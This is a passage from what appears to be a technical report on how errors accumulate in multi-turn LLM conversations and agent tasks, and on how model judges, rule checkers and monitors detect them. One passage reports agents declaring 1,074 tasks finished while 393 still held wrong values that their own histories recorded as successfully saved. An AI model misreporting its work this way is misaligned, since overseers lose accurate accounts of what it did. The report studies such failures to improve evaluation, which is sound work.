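| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3% → 69.5% | 52.5% → 52.5% | 70.2% → 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4% → 68.2% | 60.0% → 62.5% | 78.9% → 0% |

Removing replies helped on the split tasks and made little difference on CollabLLM, where the gaps amount to one or two problems out of 40. It severely hurt performance on τ²-bench, where agents without the results of their earlier calls repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps. The effect was also mixed within real chats, where removing replies helped when the user made a new request or gave feedback, but hurt when the user carried on from what the assistant had written.

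The pattern held for all three models, so the kind of task explains most of the disagreement about whether to remove replies. The pattern also fits the ThReadMed-QA result, where three of five models did worse when physicians' answers replaced their own. The τ²-bench condition is extreme, though, because it deletes facts returned by the backend as well as the agent's words. An experiment on error propagation would keep the tool results and remove or correct only the agent's messages.

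The split-task figures also replicate the result on newer models. The researchers had chosen difficult problems, which can exaggerate the gain, but they also ran gpt-5.4-mini on all 107 database instructions. It scored 56.1% with the full history and 69.2% without its own replies. Earlier replies were therefore still lowering the scores of 2026 models on this kind of task.

Most passages in those replies do no harm. The researchers took 111 passages from 30 split-task conversations and ran the final turn repeatedly with and without each one. On average, removing a passage raised accuracy by only two percentage points. Sixteen passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. Removing passages one at a time is a better way to locate harmful text than deleting every reply, but it takes thousands of runs and would miss an error that appears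 in two passages, because removing one leaves the other.

### Blaming earlier replies without removing them

It takes less work to use a model judge to classify the cause of each failure. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o conversations that ended in a wrong answer and had it classify the cause as an error in an earlier reply, an earlier reply that was correct but misleading, or a new mistake in the final turn. GPT-4o attributed 70–90% of the failures to earlier replies. Chen and colleagues call the underlying tendency contextual inertia, in which a model sticks to its previous reasoning even after the user has corrected or added to the information.

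This attribution wasn't tested by changing the conversation history. GPT-4o's input included an early mistake and a wrong final answer, but it didn't show whether the final answer would have been right without the mistake. The choice of conversations also raises the percentage, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once. This excludes most problems that were too hard for the model.

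Şenol's paired test gives a rough check, because it shows which failures disappeared when the replies did. GPT-4o-mini failed 15 problems with its replies in the history and solved 12 of those (80%) without them. For Llama 4 Scout the figure is six out of seven. For Mistral-7B it is 16 out of 45, or 36%, because the model couldn't solve most of the problems under either condition. A figure of 70–90% is therefore plausible for problems that a model can otherwise solve, but it isn't the share of all errors in conversations that earlier replies cause. (Each condition had one scored run per problem, so chance accounts for some of the changes.)

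Chen and colleagues also offer as evidence that a model's last two replies are usually very similar, whether the final answer is right or wrong. But some similarity is expected when the last message adds one detail to a maths problem. Their training results are more persuasive. They rewarded models for final answers that were correct and that the same model would likely give if it had all the information in one message. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on split maths problems rose from 64% to 86%. After training, the model's final replies were less similar to the previous ones when the history was poor, and remained similar when it was good.

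A model that reviews a conversation can also be misled by errors in it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* used GPT-5-mini as a reviewer to work out what the user wanted and pass a summary to the assistant. On difficult split maths problems, the assistant's accuracy was 80% when the reviewer saw only the user's messages and 40% when it also saw the assistant's replies. On code, the figures were 53% and 11%. These are single trials on small sets of problems, but the gaps are large. Telling the reviewer to ignore the assistant's reasoning didn't close them.

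### A hundred turns with and without a correct summary

Conversations built from split instructions rarely last more than nine turns. Şenol's second experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations, with questions adjusted to the model's ability.

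In one condition the model received the whole conversation, including its own answers. In the other it received the current message and the program's summary of the correct state after the previous turn.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
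| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy collapsed even in conversations that used only easy questions, so harder questions don't explain the collapse. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10–0.14 with the full history and 0.82–0.86 with the summary. Over all 100 turns and all kinds of conversation, the summary raised accuracy by 0.52 to 0.59.

These results are strong evidence that the summary helps, but they don't show why the model does worse without it, because the summary changes several things at once. It shortens the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred by turn 100, removes the model's earlier answers and supplies the correct state. Suppose the question at turn 60 is how many crates a warehouse holds. The model can read the number from one line of the summary, but with the full history it may have to find and add up every delivery and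 transfer in the previous 59 turns. It could get that total wrong even if all its earlier answers were right.

Two more conditions would help separate the causes. A history with only the user's messages would show how the model performs without its earlier answers, and a history with every answer corrected would show the effect of the errors in those answers. Şenol acknowledges that the experiment had no user-only condition and doesn't separate the effects of length, the number of updates and accumulated errors.

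The collapse within twenty turns also differs sharply from the near-perfect accuracy at turn 100 that Sinha and colleagues found for large models with an error-free history. Those models were bigger, tracked only one total and could read the correct previous total in the last reply. Şenol's models tracked many quantities and had their own mistakes in the history. Because the task, the model and the design all differ, comparing the two studies can't show which of these matters most. Şenol also left out a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, because it answered even the harder calibration questions too accurately. Those questions tested single turns, so the result doesn't show how the model would do after 100 turns.

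### No dependable warning

A company running such a system wouldn't have the correct answers, so Şenol checked whether signals that don't require them could warn of the collapse. Consistency measures whether repeated answers to the same message agree. Coherence measures whether neighbouring reasoning steps avoid contradicting each other, and stability measures whether repeated replies use similar wording. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with the full history.

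| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell, but slowly and mostly after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Stability rose. A model with the wrong state can repeat the same wrong answer and justify it coherently.

Automatic alarms did little better when Şenol tested them in the summary condition, where accuracy fell only when the questions became harder at a planned point. For Llama 3 70B, an alarm based on coherence went off in 11 of the 18 conversations with a planned change, but also in six of the 12 without one. For Gemma 3 12B, it went off in 16 of 18 and three of 12.

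Part of the difficulty is statistical, and would remain even if someone checked every answer. Suppose an alarm goes off when average accuracy over the last W turns of m conversations drops below a threshold. To detect a real drop 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop δ must be at least

δ ≥ (1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong mark before and after the drop. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and W is 20, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24 in one conversation and 0.10 across six. The formula assumes that the monitor checks once. In simulations of alarms that checked at every turn, a single conversation needed a drop of about 0.5. Şenol therefore suggests pooling conversations, or asking the system the same question again without its history and comparing the answers.

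### Correcting the history but not the backend

Correcting the history can make the outcome worse when the agent changes a database. If an agent books the wrong flight and a researcher rewrites the transcript to show the right one, the wrong booking is still in the database, and the agent no longer has any reason to fix it.

In November 2026, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, for example in a weekly plan. Then gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 took over from the same saved state, with different versions of the history. The recovery score was the share of up to three unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

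Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value lowered recovery from 50% to 44%. Both edits put the correct value in the history, so its presence alone isn't enough to improve recovery. The edits also differ in who supplies the value, where it appears and whether the wrong value remains visible, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why the rewritten history did worse. Many runs reached the limit of 24 steps, more often with the rewritten history than with the note.

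In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it changed a database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They independently varied whether the history showed the change as a success or a failure, and whether they kept or undid the change itself. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
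|---|---|---|
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |

Models did better when the history matched the database. The researchers tested six more models, including gemini-3.1-pro-preview and grok-4.6, and the effect was clear in six of the eight. Because the researchers created the mismatches, the design doesn't show how often they occur in use. But in the runs that supplied the wrong saved values for the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of those still held a wrong value that the agent's own history recorded as successfully saved.

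An evaluator who tests an agent on reference history therefore has to restore the backend as well as the messages. In 1990, Hirschman and colleagues similarly proposed reloading the table of flights along with the recorded query when testing airline systems.

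## Checking every turn with rules and model judges

Most of the experiments with altered histories used tasks where a program could check every answer. In customer service, finding an error often requires reading what the agent wrote. Evaluators use model judges for this, sometimes with programs that check fixed rules. Both make mistakes, and even a judge that wrongly flags one good turn in fifty can badly distort a measurement of how errors accumulate.

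### How TD-EVAL scores a conversation

TD-EVAL, the method from Acikgoz and colleagues, scores individual turns first and then compares whole conversations. In the first step, a model judge, GPT-4o by default, rates each reply from 1 to 5 on conversation cohesion, backend consistency and policy compliance, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

The judge's policy prompt changes with the subject. Under the restaurant prompt, if the database returns only a count, the agent should report it and, if necessary, ask for more details. If the database returns restaurants, the agent should present them unless it still lacks something important. The judge writes its score first, then justifies it in at most two sentences.

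In the invented airline conversation, the agent quoted a $75 fee instead of $50. A good judge with the fee rules in its prompt might give that turn 5 for cohesion, 5 for backend consistency (the database results didn't include the fee) and 1 for policy. The average of 3.7 makes the reply look mediocre, so an evaluator looking for errors needs the three separate scores.

In the second step, two agents each hold a conversation about the same task, and the judge picks the better one or calls them equal. TD-EVAL turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every agent starts at 1000. In the usual formula, the expected score of agent A against agent B is

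E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32, an agent rated 1000 gains 16 points for beating an equal and 24 for beating an agent rated 1200.

### What the human study tested

Acikgoz and colleagues used their own networks to recruit ten annotators with graduate-level backgrounds in computer science, who rated simulated conversations in two rounds. In the first round, all ten rated the same five conversations, and nearly 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5. Ordinary kappa can be very low for such lopsided ratings even when raters mostly agree, so Acikgoz and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which is more stable. The annotators' AC1 was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

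In the second round, nine of them each rated ten different conversations, 90 in total, with 490 turns. The table compares their ratings with three automatic measures. The researchers adapted LMUnit, another model-based scorer, to the same three qualities.

| Measure | Agreement on turns | Agreement on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| TD-EVAL | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| LMUnit | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MultiWOZ Success or τ-bench reward | – | 0.41 |

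TD-EVAL agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But its advantage over the traditional measures was mainly on MultiWOZ, where its agreement with people was 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the Success rate. On τ-bench, its agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the reward.

The high ratings also make it hard to tell how well the judge finds errors. Acikgoz and colleagues also report Randolph's kappa, which assumes that 20% agreement would occur by chance when there are five possible ratings. TD-EVAL's turn-level value of 0.50 means the judge and the annotator gave the same rating about 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). A program that gave every turn a 5 would match that agreement if 60% of the human ratings were 5s. The study doesn't report how many of the turns that people rated 1 or 2 also got a low score from the judge, which is needed to know whether the judge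 finds errors.

(The printed instructions add some doubt. They ask for ratings from 1, the worst, to 5, the best, but then number "Very Good" as 1 and "Very Bad" as 5. This may be only a formatting slip.)

The annotators rated conversations one at a time, so the study doesn't test the pairwise comparisons behind the Elo ratings.

### Turn rankings and dialogue rankings

Seven models from 2024 or earlier have both kinds of score.

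| Model | Average turn score | Rank by turns | Elo rating | Rank by Elo | Wins in 1,488 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.47 | 1 | 1280 | 1 | 1,237 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.39 | 2 | 961 | 5 | 708 |
| Mistral Large | 4.24 | 3 | 989 | 4 | 659 |
| GPT-4o | 4.20 | 4 | 1107 | 2 | 861 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.05 | 5 | 1037 | 3 | 743 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 6 | 901 | 6 | 591 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.69 | 7 | 724 | 7 | 265 |

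(OpenAI's o1 had the highest turn score of all, 4.49, but it has no Elo rating.)

The same model is first in both rankings, and the same two are last. Among the rest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each rise two places when the judge compares whole conversations, and Llama 3.1 405B falls three. GPT-4o, which also played the user, was the judge and may have preferred conversations in its own style. The two OpenAI models may instead have been better at finishing tasks, and it isn't possible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

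Acikgoz and colleagues also tested Llama 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges for the turn scores. Both ranked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude in the same order as the GPT-4o judge had. This is somewhat reassuring about the turn scores, but the test didn't cover the pairwise comparisons, where the OpenAI models gained.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the comparisons, because each result changes the ratings used to score the next one. Llama 3.1 405B won more comparisons than Mistral Large and lost fewer, yet has the lower rating. The gap between fourth and fifth place therefore means little.

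The paper's July 2025 version gives two conflicting sets of Elo ratings. The table above uses the leaderboard's ratings, but the paper's text puts Claude at 1514 after 571 wins in 600 comparisons and Mistral second at 1069. The different number of comparisons suggests that the text describes an earlier run. The project page from Acikgoz and colleagues repeats the leaderboard's figure for Claude, but also the text's conclusion that Mistral does better on whole conversations than its turn scores suggest, because it recovers from local errors. The leaderboard doesn't support this conclusion, since Mistral ranks third of the seven on turn scores and fourth on Elo.

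### Facts as constraints

A program can check some facts in a conversation without a judge's opinion. Labruna and Magnini (2024), in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, treat a dialogue as a puzzle in which every mention of a cuisine, area, price or number of results is a blank to fill in. In their example, a database holds three restaurants, all in the centre:

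| Name | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Taberna | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | Lebanese | cheap |

A user asks for Spanish food, and the system says there are three such restaurants. The user then asks for a cheap one that serves Spanish food, and the system offers Beirut, describing it correctly as cheap and Lebanese. The check has four steps:

1. Find the blanks and note what the dialogue put in them, such as "Spanish", "three", "cheap" and "Lebanese".
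2. Write down the rules that the blanks must obey.
3. Have a constraint solver, a program for this kind of puzzle, list every way of filling the blanks that obeys the rules and fits the database.
4. Compare the dialogue with that list. If it isn't there, find the most similar valid version.

There are six kinds of rule. First, a value must be of the right type, so a cuisine can't appear where an area belongs. Second, mentions of the same thing must match across the dialogue. Third, alternatives within one message must differ. The other three check what the system says against the database. If it says that no entries match, there must be none. If it says that some do, there must be at least one. If it says how many match, the number must be correct.

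In the example, "three" breaks the rule about numbers and "Lebanese" breaks the rule about matching mentions. Changing "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna" would repair the dialogue.

A checker that read only the second reply and the database would pass it, because Beirut exists, is cheap and serves Lebanese food. To catch the error, the checker also needs the user's request for Spanish food.

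Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, compared checking whole dialogues with checking each turn separately. They took 108 MultiWOZ dialogues and planted errors in half of them by randomly changing values so that they no longer fitted the database. Random guessing would therefore classify 50% of the dialogues correctly as consistent or inconsistent. Given human annotations of the facts in the whole dialogue, the solver classified 91.6% correctly. When it checked each turn separately and rejected a dialogue if any turn failed, accuracy fell to 79.0%.

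Because the errors were planted, the result is good evidence that checking one turn at a time loses information. But the paper reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the extra mistakes were missed errors. Some could be false alarms, since rejecting a dialogue after a single failed turn gives the checker more chances to raise one.

Accuracy was lower still when GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, extracted the facts, even though the solver had the whole dialogue. It was 75.9%, or about 26 wrong verdicts in 108, compared with nine. The solver applies its rules perfectly, but it can't correct a fact that GPT-4o extracted incorrectly. A newer model would probably extract facts better.

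Real conversations may be harder for the solver than these. Labruna and colleagues first removed about 10% of the original dialogues because they were already inconsistent, and they used the solver to help find them. This could have removed some dialogues on which the solver would have raised false alarms. Someone also has to decide which mentions should match, since a user may ask for Spanish food and later switch to Lebanese. The six rules cover facts, so they wouldn't catch an agent that changes a booking without permission.

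A consistency score can also be low because some of the tasks are impossible. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5-Turbo filled in the blanks of 131 restaurant dialogues, and only 15% were fully consistent. But 56 of the dialogues had no valid solution for their database, and the model filled in the blanks anyway. Among the other 75, about 27% were consistent.

### When the judge lacks earlier evidence

Model judges have the same difficulty when they receive only part of a conversation. In *ToolTurns*, a simulated user makes an initial request and two follow-ups, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, assesses whether the agent fulfilled each one. (A request may span several turns, as defined here, because it can include clarifying questions and answers.) The judge receives only the messages and tool results for the current request. If an agent looks up a basketball team's schedule for the first request and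 reuses it for the second, the judge may conclude that the agent made the schedule up.

All nine models in the test scored lower on both follow-ups than on the initial request. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 75% of initial requests, 65% of first follow-ups and 69% of second follow-ups. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 65%, 56% and 50%. The decline is consistent with error accumulation, but the missing evidence may also have lowered the follow-up scores, and *ToolTurns* acknowledges that nobody has measured by how much. Rejudging a sample of the follow-ups with the earlier tool results included would show how much of the decline comes from the judge.

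A judge's reliability also depends on what it is judging. In *ToolTurns*, the judge agreed with people fairly well on whether the agent fulfilled a request (a kappa of 0.68) and less well on the quality of the dialogue (0.53). The nine models ranked very differently on the two kinds of score, with a correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score and the second-worst success rate. In one conversation, the model scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests, so a high quality score is poor evidence that a conversation contains no serious errors.

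### Which turn caused the failure?

When a conversation fails, developers usually want to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided that later steps adjusted to the correction. The paper's Who&When dataset contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents that answer questions using the web and other tools. A step is one agent's action, so a single turn, as this report defines it, could contain dozens of steps.

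The definition describes rerunning a system with the mistake corrected, but three experts applied it by reading the logs instead. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. They then discussed the cases until they agreed. Some of the reference answers may therefore be wrong, which would limit how well any judge can score.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model judge:

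- The judge reads the whole log and names the decisive step.
- The judge goes through the log step by step and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't accurate enough for practical use either. The step-by-step method has a weakness, because one false alarm ends the search. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good steps has a 49% chance of reaching step 15.

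Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested several of them on Who&When in October 2026 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The table shows how often each named the right step.

| Model | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
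| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

Random guesses would be right about 11% of the time on the short logs and 3% on the long ones. The percentages imply that the test had only 28 long logs, so the best and worst models differ by just four logs there. It is clearer that even these models pick the wrong step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

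Zheng and colleagues also compared reading the whole log with going step by step, but only for seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the models found the right step 18% of the time on average when reading the whole log and 13% when going step by step. On long logs, the figures were 4% for the whole log and 6% for step by step. These scores are too close to chance to show which method would work better for a strong judge.

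The small models' activations contained more information about the decisive step than their answers did. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify that step from a model's activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe was correct on 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were correct on at most 14%. The probe was trained on labelled failures from the same dataset, so part of its success may come from regularities such as where decisive errors usually fall. Changing how Qwen used its internal signals, without giving it the answer, raised its own accuracy to 30%. This requires access to the model's internals.

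### Finding the entry that went wrong

Errors are easier to locate when the system keeps a structured record of what the user wants. In an example from *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, a customer says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a request for a flight before 6 p.m., which excludes every flight the customer would accept. The customer's rejection of the assistant's proposal shows that something is wrong, but not which entry in the record is incorrect.

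For each thing the customer might want, the paper's method, Loci, identifies which entries in the record would have to be wrong. Suppose the record lists Wednesday, before 6 p.m. and nonstop, each entry has a 90% chance of being right, and four flights remain possible after the rejection. In a simplified version of the method, a flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for each entry it fits and 0.1 for each entry it contradicts.

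| Flight | Entries it contradicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 7 p.m., nonstop | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 |
| Wednesday 8 p.m., nonstop | Before 6 p.m. | 0.081 |
| Thursday 3 p.m., nonstop | Wednesday | 0.081 |
| Thursday 7 p.m., one stop | All three | 0.001 |

An entry's score is the share of the total weight (0.244) that belongs to flights it excludes. "Before 6 p.m." scores 0.163 / 0.244, or 67%. "Wednesday" scores 34% and "nonstop" less than 1%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several entries may be wrong at once. The system deletes the highest-scoring entry if its score is very high, asks the customer to confirm it if the score is moderate, and leaves the record unchanged if the score is low.

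In tests on MultiWOZ with planted errors, the entry that Loci ranked first was an error 75.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative, which only counts how many options each deletion would restore. Choosing at random found an error 52.8% of the time, because the records were short and often contained more than one. In a version of 20 Questions with errors planted at half of the turns, Loci's first choice was an error 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative.

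These accuracies are higher than those on Who&When mainly because the task is much easier. Loci needs a finite list of things the user might want and a user who doesn't change their mind. It also finds only misunderstandings, so it would miss other errors, such as a misquoted fee.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* also had Llama 3.1 8B look for its own mistakes in free-form games of 20 Questions. Repairs that followed Loci's ranking needed 41% fewer additional exchanges than repairs that followed the model's own ranking. The paper suggests that whatever made the model misread an answer may also stop it from noticing the mistake later. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so a current model might diagnose itself better. Even so, the result is a reason to use a separate judge.

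None of these studies uses conversations with planted errors to directly compare how well a model judge performs on single turns, whole transcripts and summaries. Labruna and colleagues made the closest comparison, but they used a constraint solver and did not include summaries.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of good turns, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it passes every turn of an error-free twenty-turn conversation is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so it flags at least one turn in about a third of such conversations. The table shows the same calculation for other false-flag rates and conversation lengths.

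| False alarms per turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

The judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per turn to flag no more than 5% of perfect twenty-turn conversations. Asking several questions about each turn makes this harder. TD-EVAL asks three, which is 60 questions in twenty turns. With a 2% false-alarm rate on each question, a judge would wrongly flag 70% of perfect conversations. If the judge's mistakes cluster in a few unusual conversations, it will wrongly flag fewer perfect conversations.

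False alarms can also look like error accumulation. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of correct turns, the survival curve for a system that never makes a mistake would fall to 67% by turn 20, just as it would for a perfectly checked system with a constant 2% chance of error per turn.

When errors are rare, most flags are false. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong turns and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In 1,000 twenty-turn conversations, 100 of which contain one wrong turn each, it would flag 80 wrong turns and about 398 good ones. It would flag at least one turn in about 385 conversations, and about 299 of those contain no errors.

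If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a standard correction recovers the true share of wrong turns:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the judge flagged 478 of 20,000 turns, or 2.39%, so the formula gives a true rate of (2.39 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 0.5%, which is the correct count of 100 wrong turns. But if the evaluator thinks the false-alarm rate is 2.2%, the formula gives about 49. When the system rarely errs, a small mistake in measuring the judge changes the estimate a lot.

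### Making the checks more reliable

Running the same judge twice and counting only the errors both runs flag would cut a 2% false alarm rate to 0.04% only if the runs made independent mistakes, which is unlikely. When Acikgoz and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same replies, its average scores barely changed. This consistency is good for repeatability, but it suggests that the judge would often repeat a false alarm too. A different model or a fixed rule makes a better second check. Requiring two flags also means missing more real errors. If two independent judges each catch 80% of errors, both will catch the same error only 64% of the time.

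Fixed rules, or deterministic checks, give the same result every time and work well when a rule is exact. Rabinovich and colleagues' near-miss detector is one example. A program can also compare a quoted fee with the correct one, if the fee is extracted reliably, or check that the customer sent a message between the agent's list of details and its change to the booking. A person or a model still has to decide whether "I suppose that works" counts as an explicit yes.

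Some exact rules rarely apply. *ToolTurns* fails a request if every tool result is documentation instead of data, and leaves all other requests to the judge. The rule decided only 20 of 70,740 requests.

Better evidence and clearer standards can also help the judge. In *AutoEval-ToD*, Jain, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) have a model examine a system's internal states as well as its replies, which could reveal a wrong entry in the record before it affects a message. In *Pre-Act*, Rawat, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a GPT-4 judge a list of milestones for each task, including which ones must come before others. GPT-4 drafts the list and people correct it. An airline's list might put "the customer agreed to the fee" before "the agent changed the booking", so the judge has to look for the agreement. Correcting the list takes human effort, but the evaluator can reuse it for every conversation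 about that task.

Severity levels help evaluators decide which flags people should read. A company could have staff read every flag that involves a charge or a booking change, and only a sample of those about tone or wording. A program can do most of this sorting from the tool log, without running the model judge again.

People should also read some turns that the judge passed, because checking only the turns it flagged, as Cao and colleagues did, doesn't reveal the errors it missed. Those errors can be hard to find by random sampling. In the example above, the judge misses 20 wrong turns among about 19,500 that it passes, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 1,000 of them, on average, to find one.

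Planting errors is a less laborious way to estimate how many the judge misses. For example, an evaluator can change a correct fee to a wrong one in 200 conversations and count how often the judge flags it. Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the evaluator should copy the kinds of mistakes reviewers have found in real conversations.

An evaluator studying how errors accumulate should plant the same error early and late in the conversation to check whether the judge catches it equally often. Suppose the judge catches 60% of wrong fees at turn 3 and 90% at turn 18, perhaps because later messages mention the fee again. If a system misquotes fees at a steady 5% of turns, its measured error rate would rise from 3% to 4.5% even though the system got no worse. The evaluator should also compare false alarm rates on error-free turns early and late, since a judge that becomes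 stricter as the transcript grows would also make a steady system appear to get worse.
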